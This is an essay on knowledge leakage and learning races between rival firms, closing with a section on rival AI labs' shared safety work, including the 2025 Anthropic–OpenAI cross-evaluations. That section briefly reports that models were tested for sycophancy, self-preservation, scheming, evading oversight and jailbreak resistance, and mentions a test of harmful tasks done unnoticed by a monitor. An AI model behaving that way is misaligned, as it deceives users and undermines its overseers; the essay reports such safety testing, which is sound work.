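Some alliances offer much more to learn than others, but the Trojan-horse studies treat joint ventures as one group. In a link alliance, the partners contribute different capabilities, as when one carmaker supplies an engine and another supplies dealers in a new market. In a scale alliance, they contribute similar ones, as when two carmakers build a joint engine plant because neither could use its full capacity alone.

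*Learning from competing partners* compares link and scale alliances between competitors in Europe, North America and Asia. Link alliances were more likely to be reorganised, or to be taken over by one partner, while scale alliances more often continued without material changes. The two types were equally likely to shut down, and did so at similar ages.

The equal rate of closure fits poorly with the idea that firms leave an alliance once they have learned what they wanted. If they did, link alliances should close more often or sooner, because they offer more to learn. The higher rate of takeovers and reorganisations fits better with the bargaining version of Hamel's argument, in which the partner that is ahead in learning demands better terms. That higher rate could also have a more ordinary cause, such as one partner's decision to leave the business.

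*Asymmetric performance* examines which partners came out ahead in 135 alliances between rival carmakers from 1966 to 1995. The partners' relative market shares changed more after link alliances than after scale alliances, which the study attributes to unbalanced opportunities to learn. This is some of the best evidence that alliances between rivals can produce winners and losers. But market share can shift without learning. If one firm's engine proves popular and the other firm's dealers bring in few buyers, the first firm may gain share even though each only used what the other supplied.

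Link alliances between rivals also suit Lane and Lubatkin's theory, since the partners share their industry's basic knowledge but bring different specialised skills.

### Does the stock market reward the better learner?

Yang, Zheng and Zaheer (2015), in *Asymmetric Learning Capabilities and Stock Market Returns*, tested directly whether the better learner profits. They compared each firm's ability to learn its partner's particular know-how with the partner's ability to learn from it, using 610 research alliances in the American computing and biopharmaceutical industries between 1984 and 2003.

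They used an event study, which measures how a share price responds to news. Researchers estimate how much the share would have moved anyway, usually from the movement of the whole market, and call the rest the abnormal return. If a share rises by 3% on a day when it would otherwise have risen by 1%, the abnormal return is 2%.

Firms that were better at learning than their partners had higher abnormal returns. This advantage was larger when the partners' markets were similar and smaller when the alliance involved shared ownership. Yang and colleagues argue that shared ownership gives firms a reason to hold back from competitive learning. This fits Khanna and colleagues' incentive model, since partners that own a business together have more to lose if it fails.

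The better learner can earn a higher return even when its partner also gains. Investors might, for example, add 3% to the better learner's value and 1% to its partner's. Share prices also reflect what investors expect. Managers and investors had been reading about learning races since the late 1980s, so some of them may have bid up the better learner's shares because they believed the theory.

Firms that learn well may also have other advantages, such as better connections. *Effect of Alliance Network Asymmetry on Firm Performance and Risk* (2020) examines new product alliances whose partners had unequal ties to other firms. As the inequality in direct ties grew, a firm's abnormal returns first rose and then fell, while its risk first fell and then rose. Investors apparently saw some inequality between partners as useful, even when it did not concern learning.

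Lin, Fu and Zaheer (2019) argue in *Stand to Lose?* that firms with less learning ability become better at learning from stronger partners over time. Their study of alliances in American high-tech industries from 1990 to 2006 largely supported this, and the improvement was greater when the partners shared ownership or their technologies were further apart. This improvement could help explain why firms enter alliances they seem likely to lose, a question Inkpen raised in objecting to the idea of a race. A firm might accept a poor share of the first project if it expects to do better in later ones.

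### Chinese carmakers and their foreign partners

The best recent evidence of transfer to a partner comes from the car industry rather than patents. For decades, foreign carmakers that wanted to produce in China needed a joint venture with a Chinese firm, and a 1994 policy capped the foreign share at 50% until 2022. The government wanted technology in exchange for market access, but many multinationals felt coerced into the deal.

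In *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025) examined whether the Chinese partners learned from these ventures. Many of these partners also made cars under their own brands. Bai and colleagues used J.D. Power's records of malfunctions and drivers' ratings for nearly every model built in China from 2001 to 2014.

The study looked at each car's strengths relative to its overall quality. For example, BMW's venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's venture with First Auto Works made fuel-efficient cars. If knowledge passed through the ventures, Brilliance's own cars should have unusually strong engines and First Auto Works' own cars should be unusually fuel-efficient. Comparing overall quality would be less convincing, because good foreign firms may have chosen good Chinese partners.

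Bai and colleagues found the expected pattern, but it was modest. When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, its Chinese partner's own cars scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on the same aspect than other Chinese firms' cars. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average car from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. This similarity was 17% as strong as that between two models made by the same joint venture.

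They also tested several other explanations. The pattern persisted among ventures formed in the 1980s and 1990s, when most Chinese carmakers knew little about passenger cars, which counts against the idea that Chinese firms picked partners for their particular strengths. It also persisted when the partners' factories were in different provinces, although it was strongest when they were in the same one. Most buyers did not see the two partners' cars as close substitutes, so shared customers are an unlikely cause. Very few patents passed from the ventures to other firms.

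The learning seems to have come from watching the ventures work. It grew with the number of cars a joint venture had made, not with the Chinese firm's own experience, and it was stronger where workers moved between the firms or the firms shared suppliers. Workers who changed firms also carried knowledge to Chinese carmakers with no stake in the venture, though less of it. Little of this learning would probably have shown up in patent counts, so Mowery and colleagues' 24% may leave out many alliances in which partners learned production skills.

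Malfunction rates in Chinese firms' own cars fell by more than 75% between 2001 and 2014, and the gap with joint-venture cars narrowed from 65% to 33%. Bai and colleagues attribute 8.3% of the improvement in the Chinese partners' cars over that period to their ownership ties with the joint ventures. The estimate implies that most of the improvement would have happened without a formal partner, but it excludes whatever the whole industry learned from the presence of foreign carmakers.

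The financial gains to the Chinese partners were also small. An earlier draft of the paper, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (2023), estimates that the policy raised the sales of affiliated Chinese models by 0.9% to 3.9% from 2007 to 2014, and profits by roughly 1% to 3.5%, compared with unrestricted foreign investment. These figures do not measure what the foreign firms lost or learned in return. Those firms also gained entry to what had become the world's largest car market.

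China is an unusually good place to look for transfer, because the government demanded it and one side had far more to learn. But the similarities emerged gradually over years, which looks more like the steady absorption one would expect when people work near a better factory than like a race.

### Where races are likelier

Learning races seem most likely between firms that sell to the same customers, bring different skills and work under a contract instead of sharing ownership. Yang and colleagues found that unequal learning ability mattered more when partners served similar markets and less when they shared ownership. The studies of link alliances suggest that partners also have more to gain or lose when their skills differ.

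Shared ownership does not reduce learning itself. In the alliances Mowery and colleagues studied, partners in joint ventures grew more alike than partners with contracts did, and Chinese carmakers learned from ventures they half owned. A joint venture may transfer more knowledge between partners while giving both less reason to rush or leave. NUMMI fits this description, since rival firms with different skills owned it jointly and it lasted for a quarter of a century.

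Rivals may also pass less knowledge to each other. Among the pairs that grew more alike, Mowery and colleagues found that similarity increased less when both firms were in the same narrow industry, although only about 15 of the 191 pairs were. These firms may have been more guarded or had less to learn. *Alliances With Competitors*, which covers 227 alliances in Asia, North America and Europe, finds that rivals contributing research and production resources tend to form scale alliances. Rivals may therefore often avoid the type of alliance in which a race is most tempting.

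Firms also become more careful with experience. Friedmann (2022) found that firms learn how their partners protect knowledge and use the same practices in later alliances. Rademaker, Friedmann and Lavie (2022) report in *Knowledge Spillover and the Learning of Knowledge Protection in Alliances* that this effect is weaker for firms that had more relative absorptive capacity in the earlier alliance, so firms less able to learn a partner's technology may learn more about protecting their own.

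## How can a firm work with a rival without leaking know-how?

A firm that needs a rival's help can leave its most sensitive work out of the alliance, share ownership of the joint business, choose its partner carefully or control who talks to whom. These are ways to limit knowledge leakage, which happens when a partner learns something the firm did not mean to share. Researchers know more about which methods firms use than about how much leakage those methods prevent.

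### Keeping the alliance to research

Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, argue that direct competitors protect themselves by narrowing alliance scope, the range of activities and markets an alliance covers. For example, two makers of telephone equipment might design a component together but build and sell their products separately. Their engineers would exchange drawings and test results, but neither firm would have to show the other how it runs a factory or wins customers.

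Oxley and Sampson think a firm in any research alliance can hardly avoid revealing three kinds of information: hints about its plans or about which ideas are feasible, figures for comparing performance, and the names of people worth hiring. Limiting the alliance to research mainly protects two other kinds, tacit skills and written designs and procedures, because partners can often divide the research into parts, work on them separately and use a contract to control the documents they exchange.

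They tested the argument on 208 R&D alliances that began in 1996 and included at least one firm from electronics or telecommunications equipment. In 131 of them (63%), the partners did only R&D together. The rest added manufacturing, marketing or both. We can use the averages in the article to work out what rivals did differently.

| | Partners in the same narrow industry | Partners in different industries |
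|---|---|---|
| Number of alliances | 28 | 180 |
| Research only | 71% | 62% |
| Included manufacturing | 29% | 18% |
| Included marketing | 11% | 31% |

Rivals avoided joint marketing but not joint manufacturing. Of the 37 alliances that added marketing alone, none joined firms from the same industry.

Firms from the same country also kept to research more often. For a typical project without an industry leader, Oxley and Sampson's estimates imply that partners from different industries and different countries would go beyond research about 60% of the time. The figure falls to 40% if they share an industry, 38% if they share a country and 21% if they share both. The industry effect is less certain than the country effect, because it was significant only at the 10% level and disappeared in one analysis that estimated scope and ownership together.

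The effect of sharing a home country is more reliable but harder to interpret. Oxley and Sampson use a common home country as a sign that firms compete for the same customers, but admit this is a rough measure, especially in electronics. A firm may also add marketing to a foreign alliance because its partner knows the local market, a reason unrelated to leakage.

Antitrust law could also explain the results. Oxley and Sampson doubt this, partly because American law has treated joint research more leniently since 1984 and joint production since 1993. But the leniency they describe does not cover marketing, the activity that rivals avoided. The Federal Trade Commission made a similar distinction at NUMMI, where it banned the exchange of marketing plans but not of manufacturing methods.

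Other results suggest more strongly that firms fear leakage. Oxley and Sampson counted a firm as a leader if it appeared in a magazine's list of the top 100 technology companies. Of the alliances that combined research, manufacturing and marketing, 81% had no leader, compared with 53% of the research-only alliances. Firms that are behind risk less by showing a partner their methods and benefit more from getting a product out quickly.

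Some firms may have limited their alliances to research because they had too little in common to do anything else, rather than out of caution. Partners whose patents overlapped more were more likely to manufacture together, probably because they understood each other's technology.

### Sharing ownership

An equity joint venture also limits leakage, because both partners have money at stake and can monitor each other. Oxley and Sampson's figures imply that about 31% of the alliances that went beyond research were joint ventures, compared with 14% of research-only alliances. They conclude that narrowing an alliance and sharing its ownership can substitute for each other. Partners that do little together have less need of a joint venture, and partners that own one are more willing to widen their work together.

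This held for manufacturing but not for marketing. Partners that wanted to manufacture together tended to set up a joint venture, whereas rivals worried about marketing seem to have left it out of the alliance, whatever its form. The link with manufacturing may also be partly practical, since a shared factory needs an owner even if the partners trust each other completely.

In several of Oxley and Sampson's estimates, rivals chose joint ventures less often than other partners did, although rivals should have chosen them most often if joint ventures protected know-how well. Antitrust officials tend to examine joint ventures more closely than contracts, which may have deterred rivals. Joint ventures also tend to transfer more knowledge than contracts do, a premise of *Open Innovation Norms and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer, 1980-1999* (Frankort, 2013). A joint venture could therefore leave the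 owner of the know-how better or worse off.

### Trust and the handling of conflict

Kale, Singh and Perlmutter (2000), in *Learning and Protection of Proprietary Assets in Strategic Alliances*, argue that a firm can protect its know-how by building close ties with its partner rather than keeping its distance. They sent questionnaires to 592 American companies and received 212 complete replies, each about a single alliance. Managers rated the trust, respect and friendship between individuals at the two firms, which the researchers call relational capital. They also rated how the partners handled conflict, how much their company had learned and how well it had protected its core skills.

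Companies with closer relationships with their partners reported both more learning and better protection of their know-how. So did companies that dealt with conflicts openly and jointly. The result for protection is surprising because close contact gives engineers more chances to reveal too much. Kale and colleagues argue that people who value a relationship are less likely to exploit what they hear, and that partners who discuss their disagreements can agree on what is off-limits.

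The evidence that trust helps partners learn is stronger than the evidence that it helps them protect know-how. When Kale and colleagues estimated all the relationships at once, trust was still strongly associated with learning, but its direct association with protection was no longer statistically significant. How partners handled conflict was still associated with both learning and protection. Shared ownership and previous alliances between the partners were not significantly associated with protection, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had emphasised both factors.

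Managers also cannot easily judge what a partner has learned from them, which is a problem in other surveys too. A manager who trusts the partner will probably assume that little has leaked and may not check. Trust would then be correlated with high ratings for protection even if it did nothing to prevent leaks. A better test would be to ask each partner what it had learned and compare the answer with what the other had meant to share.

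### Choosing the partner

Firms can also try to avoid leaks by working with partners they know. Li, Eden and colleagues (2008), in *Friends, Acquaintances, or Strangers*, studied 1,159 R&D alliances and sorted partners into these three groups by their previous experience of working together. The more radical the innovation an alliance aimed for, the more likely the partners were to be friends rather than strangers. This makes sense because partners in a radical project can't specify in advance what they will need to share, so a contract protects them less.

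But firms preferred strangers to acquaintances. A little experience of a partner may be worse than none if it was disappointing, and firms that got on well may already have become friends. The result suggests that trust does not simply grow with each deal. Oxley and Sampson also found no sign that firms with an earlier alliance chose a broader scope for their next one, although only 8% of the alliances they studied were repeats.

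A partner's reputation can partly replace direct experience of working with it. Meuleman, Lockett and colleagues (2010) found this among investors who jointly financed British management buyouts between 1993 and 2003. The investors also relied less on familiar partners when there was less risk of a partner acting against their interests. Reputation may be a less reliable guide when partners share technology, because a firm that secretly learns from its partners may go unnoticed for years and keep its good reputation.

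A partner's character matters, but so does what it could do with the know-how. *Open Innovation and R&D Alliances*, which studies opportunism in biopharmaceutical alliances, describes technological breadth as both a benefit and a risk. A partner that works in many fields can contribute more to a project, but it may also have more places to use what it learns. A firm might therefore be safer with a narrow specialist it hardly knows than with a familiar partner that competes with it in several markets.

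### Controlling who talks to whom

After choosing a partner, a firm can appoint a gatekeeper, a person or small group who handles all the partner's requests for information. In the earlier example, 20 engineers answered 40 questions a week between them. A gatekeeper who spent half an hour on each question would need 20 hours a week, which most firms could spare. Delay is the larger problem, because an engineer who could have had an answer in a minute may now wait two days. The gatekeeper also has to know each subject well enough to see what an answer would reveal.

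Engineers on the joint project need less supervision if they do not also work on the firm's next product, because they cannot reveal plans they have never seen. Toyota used a similar separation when it was the firm receiving information, keeping the consultants who visited its suppliers apart from its purchasing staff. However, separation may also make it harder for the team to pass the partner's knowledge on to the rest of its own firm. GM's advisers had trouble spreading what they learned at NUMMI even though GM wanted them to, and a deliberately isolated team would have more trouble.

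A steering committee brings together senior managers from both firms to settle disputes and decide what the partners will share. Kale and colleagues asked about much of this work, including whether the partners had an explicit way to resolve conflicts, monitored contacts between managers and involved top management. They found a link between managing conflict and protecting know-how, which gives committees some support. But their measure of conflict management also included good communication and attention to cultural differences, so it is unclear which part helped. They did not ask about gatekeepers or separate teams, and the case for those rests more on reasoning and examples like Toyota's. Even a good committee works too slowly to supervise the daily conversations between engineers that worried Hamel and colleagues.

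### Patents, secrecy and neutral third parties

A patent lets a firm show an invention to its partner and still sue if the partner uses it without permission. In return, the firm has to publish the invention, and the patent covers only what the inventor can describe. It does little to protect an operator's skill or a list of failed experiments. The firm can keep such knowledge secret, but secrecy is of little use once the partner's engineers need it for their work. A confidentiality agreement helps, although the firm may struggle to prove that the partner did not work out the same method independently.

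Contracts are easier to write when the technology already exists, because the partners can agree at the outset who owns what. Oxley and Sampson therefore expected firms to feel safer in projects that make modest improvements, and to extend those projects beyond research more often. They found no clear difference, but only about 18 of their 208 alliances aimed at anything more radical, so they could easily have missed a real one.

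Two rivals can also give their knowledge to a neutral third party that tells each firm only what it needs to know. Suppose two battery makers want a common fire-safety standard. Each could send its cells and test records to an independent laboratory. The laboratory would work out a standard that both can meet, but it would not tell either firm how the other makes its cells.

Using an outside laboratory works best when the partners need an answer rather than a skill. The laboratory can report that a cell passed, but it cannot teach one firm's operators to make better cells without revealing how the other firm makes them. Its staff also need enough expertise to understand both firms' work, so either firm may want to hire them.

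A firm can learn a lot from brief answers if it can ask many questions. Suppose a rival's secret temperature setting is one of 1,024 possible values, and the laboratory will say whether it is above or below any value the firm proposes. Each answer can rule out half the remaining values, so ten questions are enough to find it. The laboratory would have to limit the number of questions as well as the detail of its answers.

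### What a narrower project loses

Each of these protections has a drawback. Narrowing the alliance reduces what the partners learn, and this loss is the easiest to overlook because it never appears in anyone's accounts. *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma* argues that how partners manage their joint learning is central to whether an alliance succeeds, so an alliance can fail even if no know-how leaks.

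Suppose two rival battery makers are planning a project with four modules. The table shows what each firm would gain from working jointly on each module and what it would expect to lose through leakage.

| Module | Gain | Loss from leakage | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-test method | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Casing | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Cell chemistry | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Production process | 15 | 24 | −9 |
| Whole project | 63 | 52 | 11 |

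Modules often depend on each other, so dropping one can reduce the gain from another. If they were independent, the firms should drop only the production process, for a net gain of 20. But if the partners cannot discuss production, they may design a cell that is expensive to make, and the gain from the chemistry might fall from 30 to 18. Sharing the chemistry would then leave each firm 7 worse off, so the firms should drop that too. They would still share the test method and the casing, for a net gain of 15.

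This narrow project is better for both firms than the full one. It cuts the leakage loss from 52 to 3 but also the gain from 63 to 18, so the firms give up more than 70% of what they could have learned or saved together.

Now suppose a joint venture would cost each firm 10 and halve its losses from leakage. The full project would then be worth 27 to each firm (63 − 26 − 10), which is more than the narrow project. A joint venture for the narrow project alone would cost more than the 1.5 it saved. This is the pattern Oxley and Sampson describe, in which firms either do little together under a contract or do more under shared ownership. With these figures, a joint venture for the full project is worthwhile if it cuts the losses by more than about 27%.

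The example assumes that the firms can estimate leakage in advance, which is optimistic. An unsure manager may exclude whatever looks sensitive, but the most sensitive modules are often the ones the firms could learn most from. Narrowing the alliance can also leave more markets in which each firm could use its partner's skills privately, which gives both more reason to race to learn in Khanna and colleagues' framework.

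Separating research from manufacturing also slows product development. Oxley and Sampson cite studies that found firms develop products faster and better when people from research, manufacturing and marketing work on them together from the start. Most of the alliances in their sample gave up that advantage. Fear of leakage may explain this, but many partners may have had no joint product to sell.

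### When three or more rivals take part

Know-how is harder to protect in an alliance with more partners. Six firms form 15 pairs, and each firm has five partners to watch. Leaks are also harder to trace. If a firm in a two-firm alliance finds its own method in its partner's product, that partner is the first suspect. In a group of six, the rival using the method may have got it from another member, and a firm that doubts it will be caught has less reason to behave well. *Multilateral alliances and innovation output* (2014) accordingly treats the tension between cooperation and competition as worse when an alliance has more than two partners.

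About 28 of Oxley and Sampson's alliances had three or more partners. In their basic estimates, these alliances were more likely than two-firm alliances to be joint ventures, but their scope was no narrower. A joint company may help because each firm can deal with one organisation instead of monitoring every other firm. With six firms, that means six relationships instead of 15. A neutral third party reduces the number of relationships in the same way.

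How knowledge moves within the group also matters. *Governance in multilateral R & D alliances* (Li, Eden and colleagues, 2012) examined 2,423 R&D alliances, 733 of them with more than two partners. It classes those with exactly three partners as chains or nets. Roughly, partners in a chain pass their contributions along a line, while partners in a net all exchange with each other. Firms were more likely to share ownership in a net, where each has more partners to worry about. Alliances with more than two partners also lasted longer when their form matched the researchers' predictions. This suggests that form matters, although, as Hamel argued, a long alliance isn't necessarily successful.

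The size of the group also affects what an industry leader gains and loses by sharing. Suppose six rivals, including the leader, each have a technique that the others lack. The leader's technique would be worth 12 to any firm that learned it, and each of the other techniques would be worth 4. If the leader swaps techniques with one rival, its lead over that rival shrinks by 8, but its lead over the four firms outside the alliance grows by 4. If all six share, the leader learns techniques worth 20, but its lead over every rival shrinks by 8. The leader would therefore prefer the whole group if it cares mainly about improving its product, but a single partner or none if it cares mainly about its lead.

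Large groups of firms may therefore find it easiest to cooperate on problems that they all face but don't compete on. For example, one research joint venture aimed to control small variations in the dimensions of car bodies, a problem every carmaker faces. It was one of 18 ventures funded by the American government that the National Academies studied by interviewing participating companies.

Know-how can also reach a third rival without any formal group. If firm B works with firm A on casings and with firm C on chemistry, B's engineers may carry A's ideas to C, although A and C have no agreement. Firm A can ask B to keep its two project teams apart, but will find it hard to check whether B has done so. In *Managing Alliance Portfolio Interdependencies for Innovation*, Frankort, Friedmann and Kavusan (2026) study the wider problem of how a firm's alliances affect one another, focusing on the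 form the firm chooses for each new alliance.

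## What have rival AI labs shared in their safety work?

AI developers have mostly kept their joint safety work narrow or conducted it through third parties, as cautious rivals do in other industries. They have tested each other's finished models and exchanged warnings about attacks, and since mid-2026 three of them have been planning a common standards body. None of these arrangements involves engineers from rival labs building a model together, the way GM and Toyota employees built cars together at NUMMI.

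### The 2025 cross-tests

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic published its results on 27 August in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day.

| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
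| Access | Public API, some filters relaxed | Public API, some filters relaxed |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Obeying the right instructions, resisting manipulation, false answers, scheming |
| Rival model's reasoning | Not available for tests | Quoted in the results |

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive its answers. A tester with this access doesn't see the training data, the training methods, or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy.

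The safeguards both companies relaxed were filters outside the model. Such a filter might block a question about explosives before it reaches the model, so a tester would learn about the filter but not about the model. The companies describe the relaxed filters only in general terms. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reports that each company opened up versions of its models with fewer safeguards, which sounds more generous than the companies' own accounts. By those accounts, these were the public models, and they still had the caution they learned in training.

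Neither company tested the other's unreleased models, which at the time included OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a more powerful version of o3, because its testing software did not work well with the API that o3-pro needed.

The exchange was not quite equal, because OpenAI saw more of how its rival's model reached an answer. Models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI printed passages of Claude Opus 4's reasoning in its results, but Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. This difference probably reflects what each company's API showed to customers at the time, rather than a concession by Anthropic for the exercise.

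Anthropic found that, overall, o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with users too readily.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In tests of how often models give false answers, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided some mistakes but made them less useful. They scored lower than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. When OpenAI's researchers read the answers from one of the jailbreak tests themselves, they concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader.

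The two companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings. They published sample conversations as well as scores, but Anthropic removed details such as how to make drugs or weapons. It also gave no figures for deception and self-preservation, because its automated tester often failed to set up those scenarios correctly. Separately, Anthropic was releasing some of its tests publicly, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing.

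Both companies were also unfamiliar with the models they were testing. Anthropic ran most of its tests through simple software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 clearly misused tools in about 6% of conversations. Bowman and colleagues blame their own setup for these errors. Testing a rival's model well requires some of its developer's practical knowledge, so better safety tests would require each lab to learn more about how the other's models work.

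OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought standard tools would make the next round easier, but Anthropic's researchers expected such close coordination to remain a small part of their safety testing because it takes so much organisation. They saw more promise in publishing tests for anyone to use. Still, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, both told Zeff that they wanted the companies to test each other's models more often.

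### The dispute over Claude

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before either company had published its results, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train a competing model or reverse engineer the service.

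OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that it was standard in the industry to test other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called the decision disappointing and pointed out that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access to its API.

The two accounts are compatible. WIRED reported, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Comparing how two models answer someone in distress is a safety test, while comparing their code could also show OpenAI where GPT-5 needed to improve before its commercial release. Anthropic would find it hard to tell OpenAI's purpose from the questions alone.

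Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse understood this promise to cover OpenAI, but The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. Zaremba said the withdrawal of access, which affected a different team at OpenAI, was unrelated to the joint tests. Carlini wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

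Anthropic also seemed worried about competition in June, when it withdrew most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding company. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, mentioned a shortage of computing power but also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was therefore willing to let OpenAI's safety researchers examine Claude while trying to keep its product teams away from it. Toyota could enforce a similar separation between its own consultants and purchasing staff, but Anthropic has to rely on OpenAI to enforce this one.

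### The Frontier Model Forum and distillation

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models or safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and model capabilities that could cause serious harm.

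The first two kinds resemble the warnings that banks exchange about fraud. If one lab discovers a prompt that gets past its safeguards, the others can check whether it works on their models. Information about dangerous capabilities is more commercially sensitive. A lab that warns rivals that its new model can find flaws in software also tells them that the model is good at understanding code. The lab need not explain how it trained the model, but its warning shows that such a model is possible.

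In April 2026 the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing data through the Forum on adversarial distillation. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. For example, a developer might send 500,000 questions to a leading model, save the answers and train a smaller model to give similar ones. Labs do this with their own models to produce cheaper versions. It is adversarial when someone does it with another company's model without permission.

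Distillation is an unusual way of passing on know-how because nobody has to explain anything. A model's answers can pass on some of its skill even if its developers could not describe how it produces them, whereas Toyota had to send trainers to California for months. A rival can learn a great deal from API access alone, though it still needs engineers and computing power and does not get the original lab's training methods.

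Labs that pool their data may catch suspicious activity that each would miss alone. Suppose a company sends 60,000 suspicious questions to each of three labs, and each lab investigates only when it sees 100,000. No lab would investigate on its own, but together they would count 180,000. To link the questions to the same company, the labs would need to compare clues such as payment details, network addresses or patterns of questions. Sharing these clues would not show one lab how another builds its models.

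All three labs gain if outsiders cannot copy their models, so most of the benefit is common in Khanna and colleagues' sense. The benefit is partly about safety, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and partly commercial, because the copy may compete with the original for customers.

### The planned standards body

In mid-2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Anthropic and Google were working on their own standards body, according to The Straits Times'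 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The safety group planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is reportedly named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan without government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李's fuller Chinese-language account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public and private regulator, but it stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected in public. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

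SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify independent auditors. The group planning it had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that the agency had enough resources.

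OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but the reported plan relies on third parties instead. The labs might still learn something about each other from incident reports, depending on how much detail SAFA required and whether it passed the reports on to its other members.

Accounts differ on whether SAFA already exists, but the evidence suggests that it was still a plan at the start of December 2026. In late September, the planning group was still considering candidates for chief executive and chair, and had not yet approached some of them. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also treated it as a plan. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, still listed a body modelled on FINRA among ideas people had floated. They might not have mentioned a private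 launch, because they were writing mainly about legislation, but the companies' own target date had not passed either.

### Firms outside the plan

Meta and many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are not expected to be in SAFA's first round of assessments. SAFA's standards could still apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and some people in the industry fear that these developers would then have to meet rules they had little part in writing.

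A similar worry came up that summer in a wider argument about how strictly to treat open-weight models. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers cannot withdraw them or update their safeguards after release. Both arguments may be right, and each side has a commercial reason to make its own.

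Meta objected to the White House plan, but it also signed a White House accord on advanced AI on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the signatories agreed to work with outside auditors and to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, so Meta may object more to compulsory oversight than to common standards.

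The Canadian developer Cohere has accepted outside testing through a different agreement, the Paris call for AI safety and security, which it signed in November 2026 along with OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and six other companies. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Cohere's signature shows that it is open to shared standards, but it doesn't show what Cohere thinks of a body designed by three larger competitors.

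### Evaluators inside the labs

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having specialists from another organisation work inside the company as evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. By the end of November, Amodei wanted Congress to make such evaluators compulsory, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

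An embedded evaluator could see much more than the researchers who tested rival models over an API in 2025. Depending on the terms of access, the evaluator might examine a model during training, read internal test results or ask engineers to explain their decisions. This information would go to the evaluator's organisation, and perhaps to the government or the public, but not directly to another lab.

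However, few people have the expertise for this work, so the same organisation might place staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic. It would hold sensitive information about two rivals, like the independent laboratory in the earlier battery example. The labs would need to agree on what evaluators may write down, whether they may move from one lab to the other and how soon they may take a job with a competitor.

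### What passes between the labs

| Arrangement | What passes | Direction | Through whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 cross-tests | Model answers and test results | Both ways between OpenAI and Anthropic | Directly, over public APIs |
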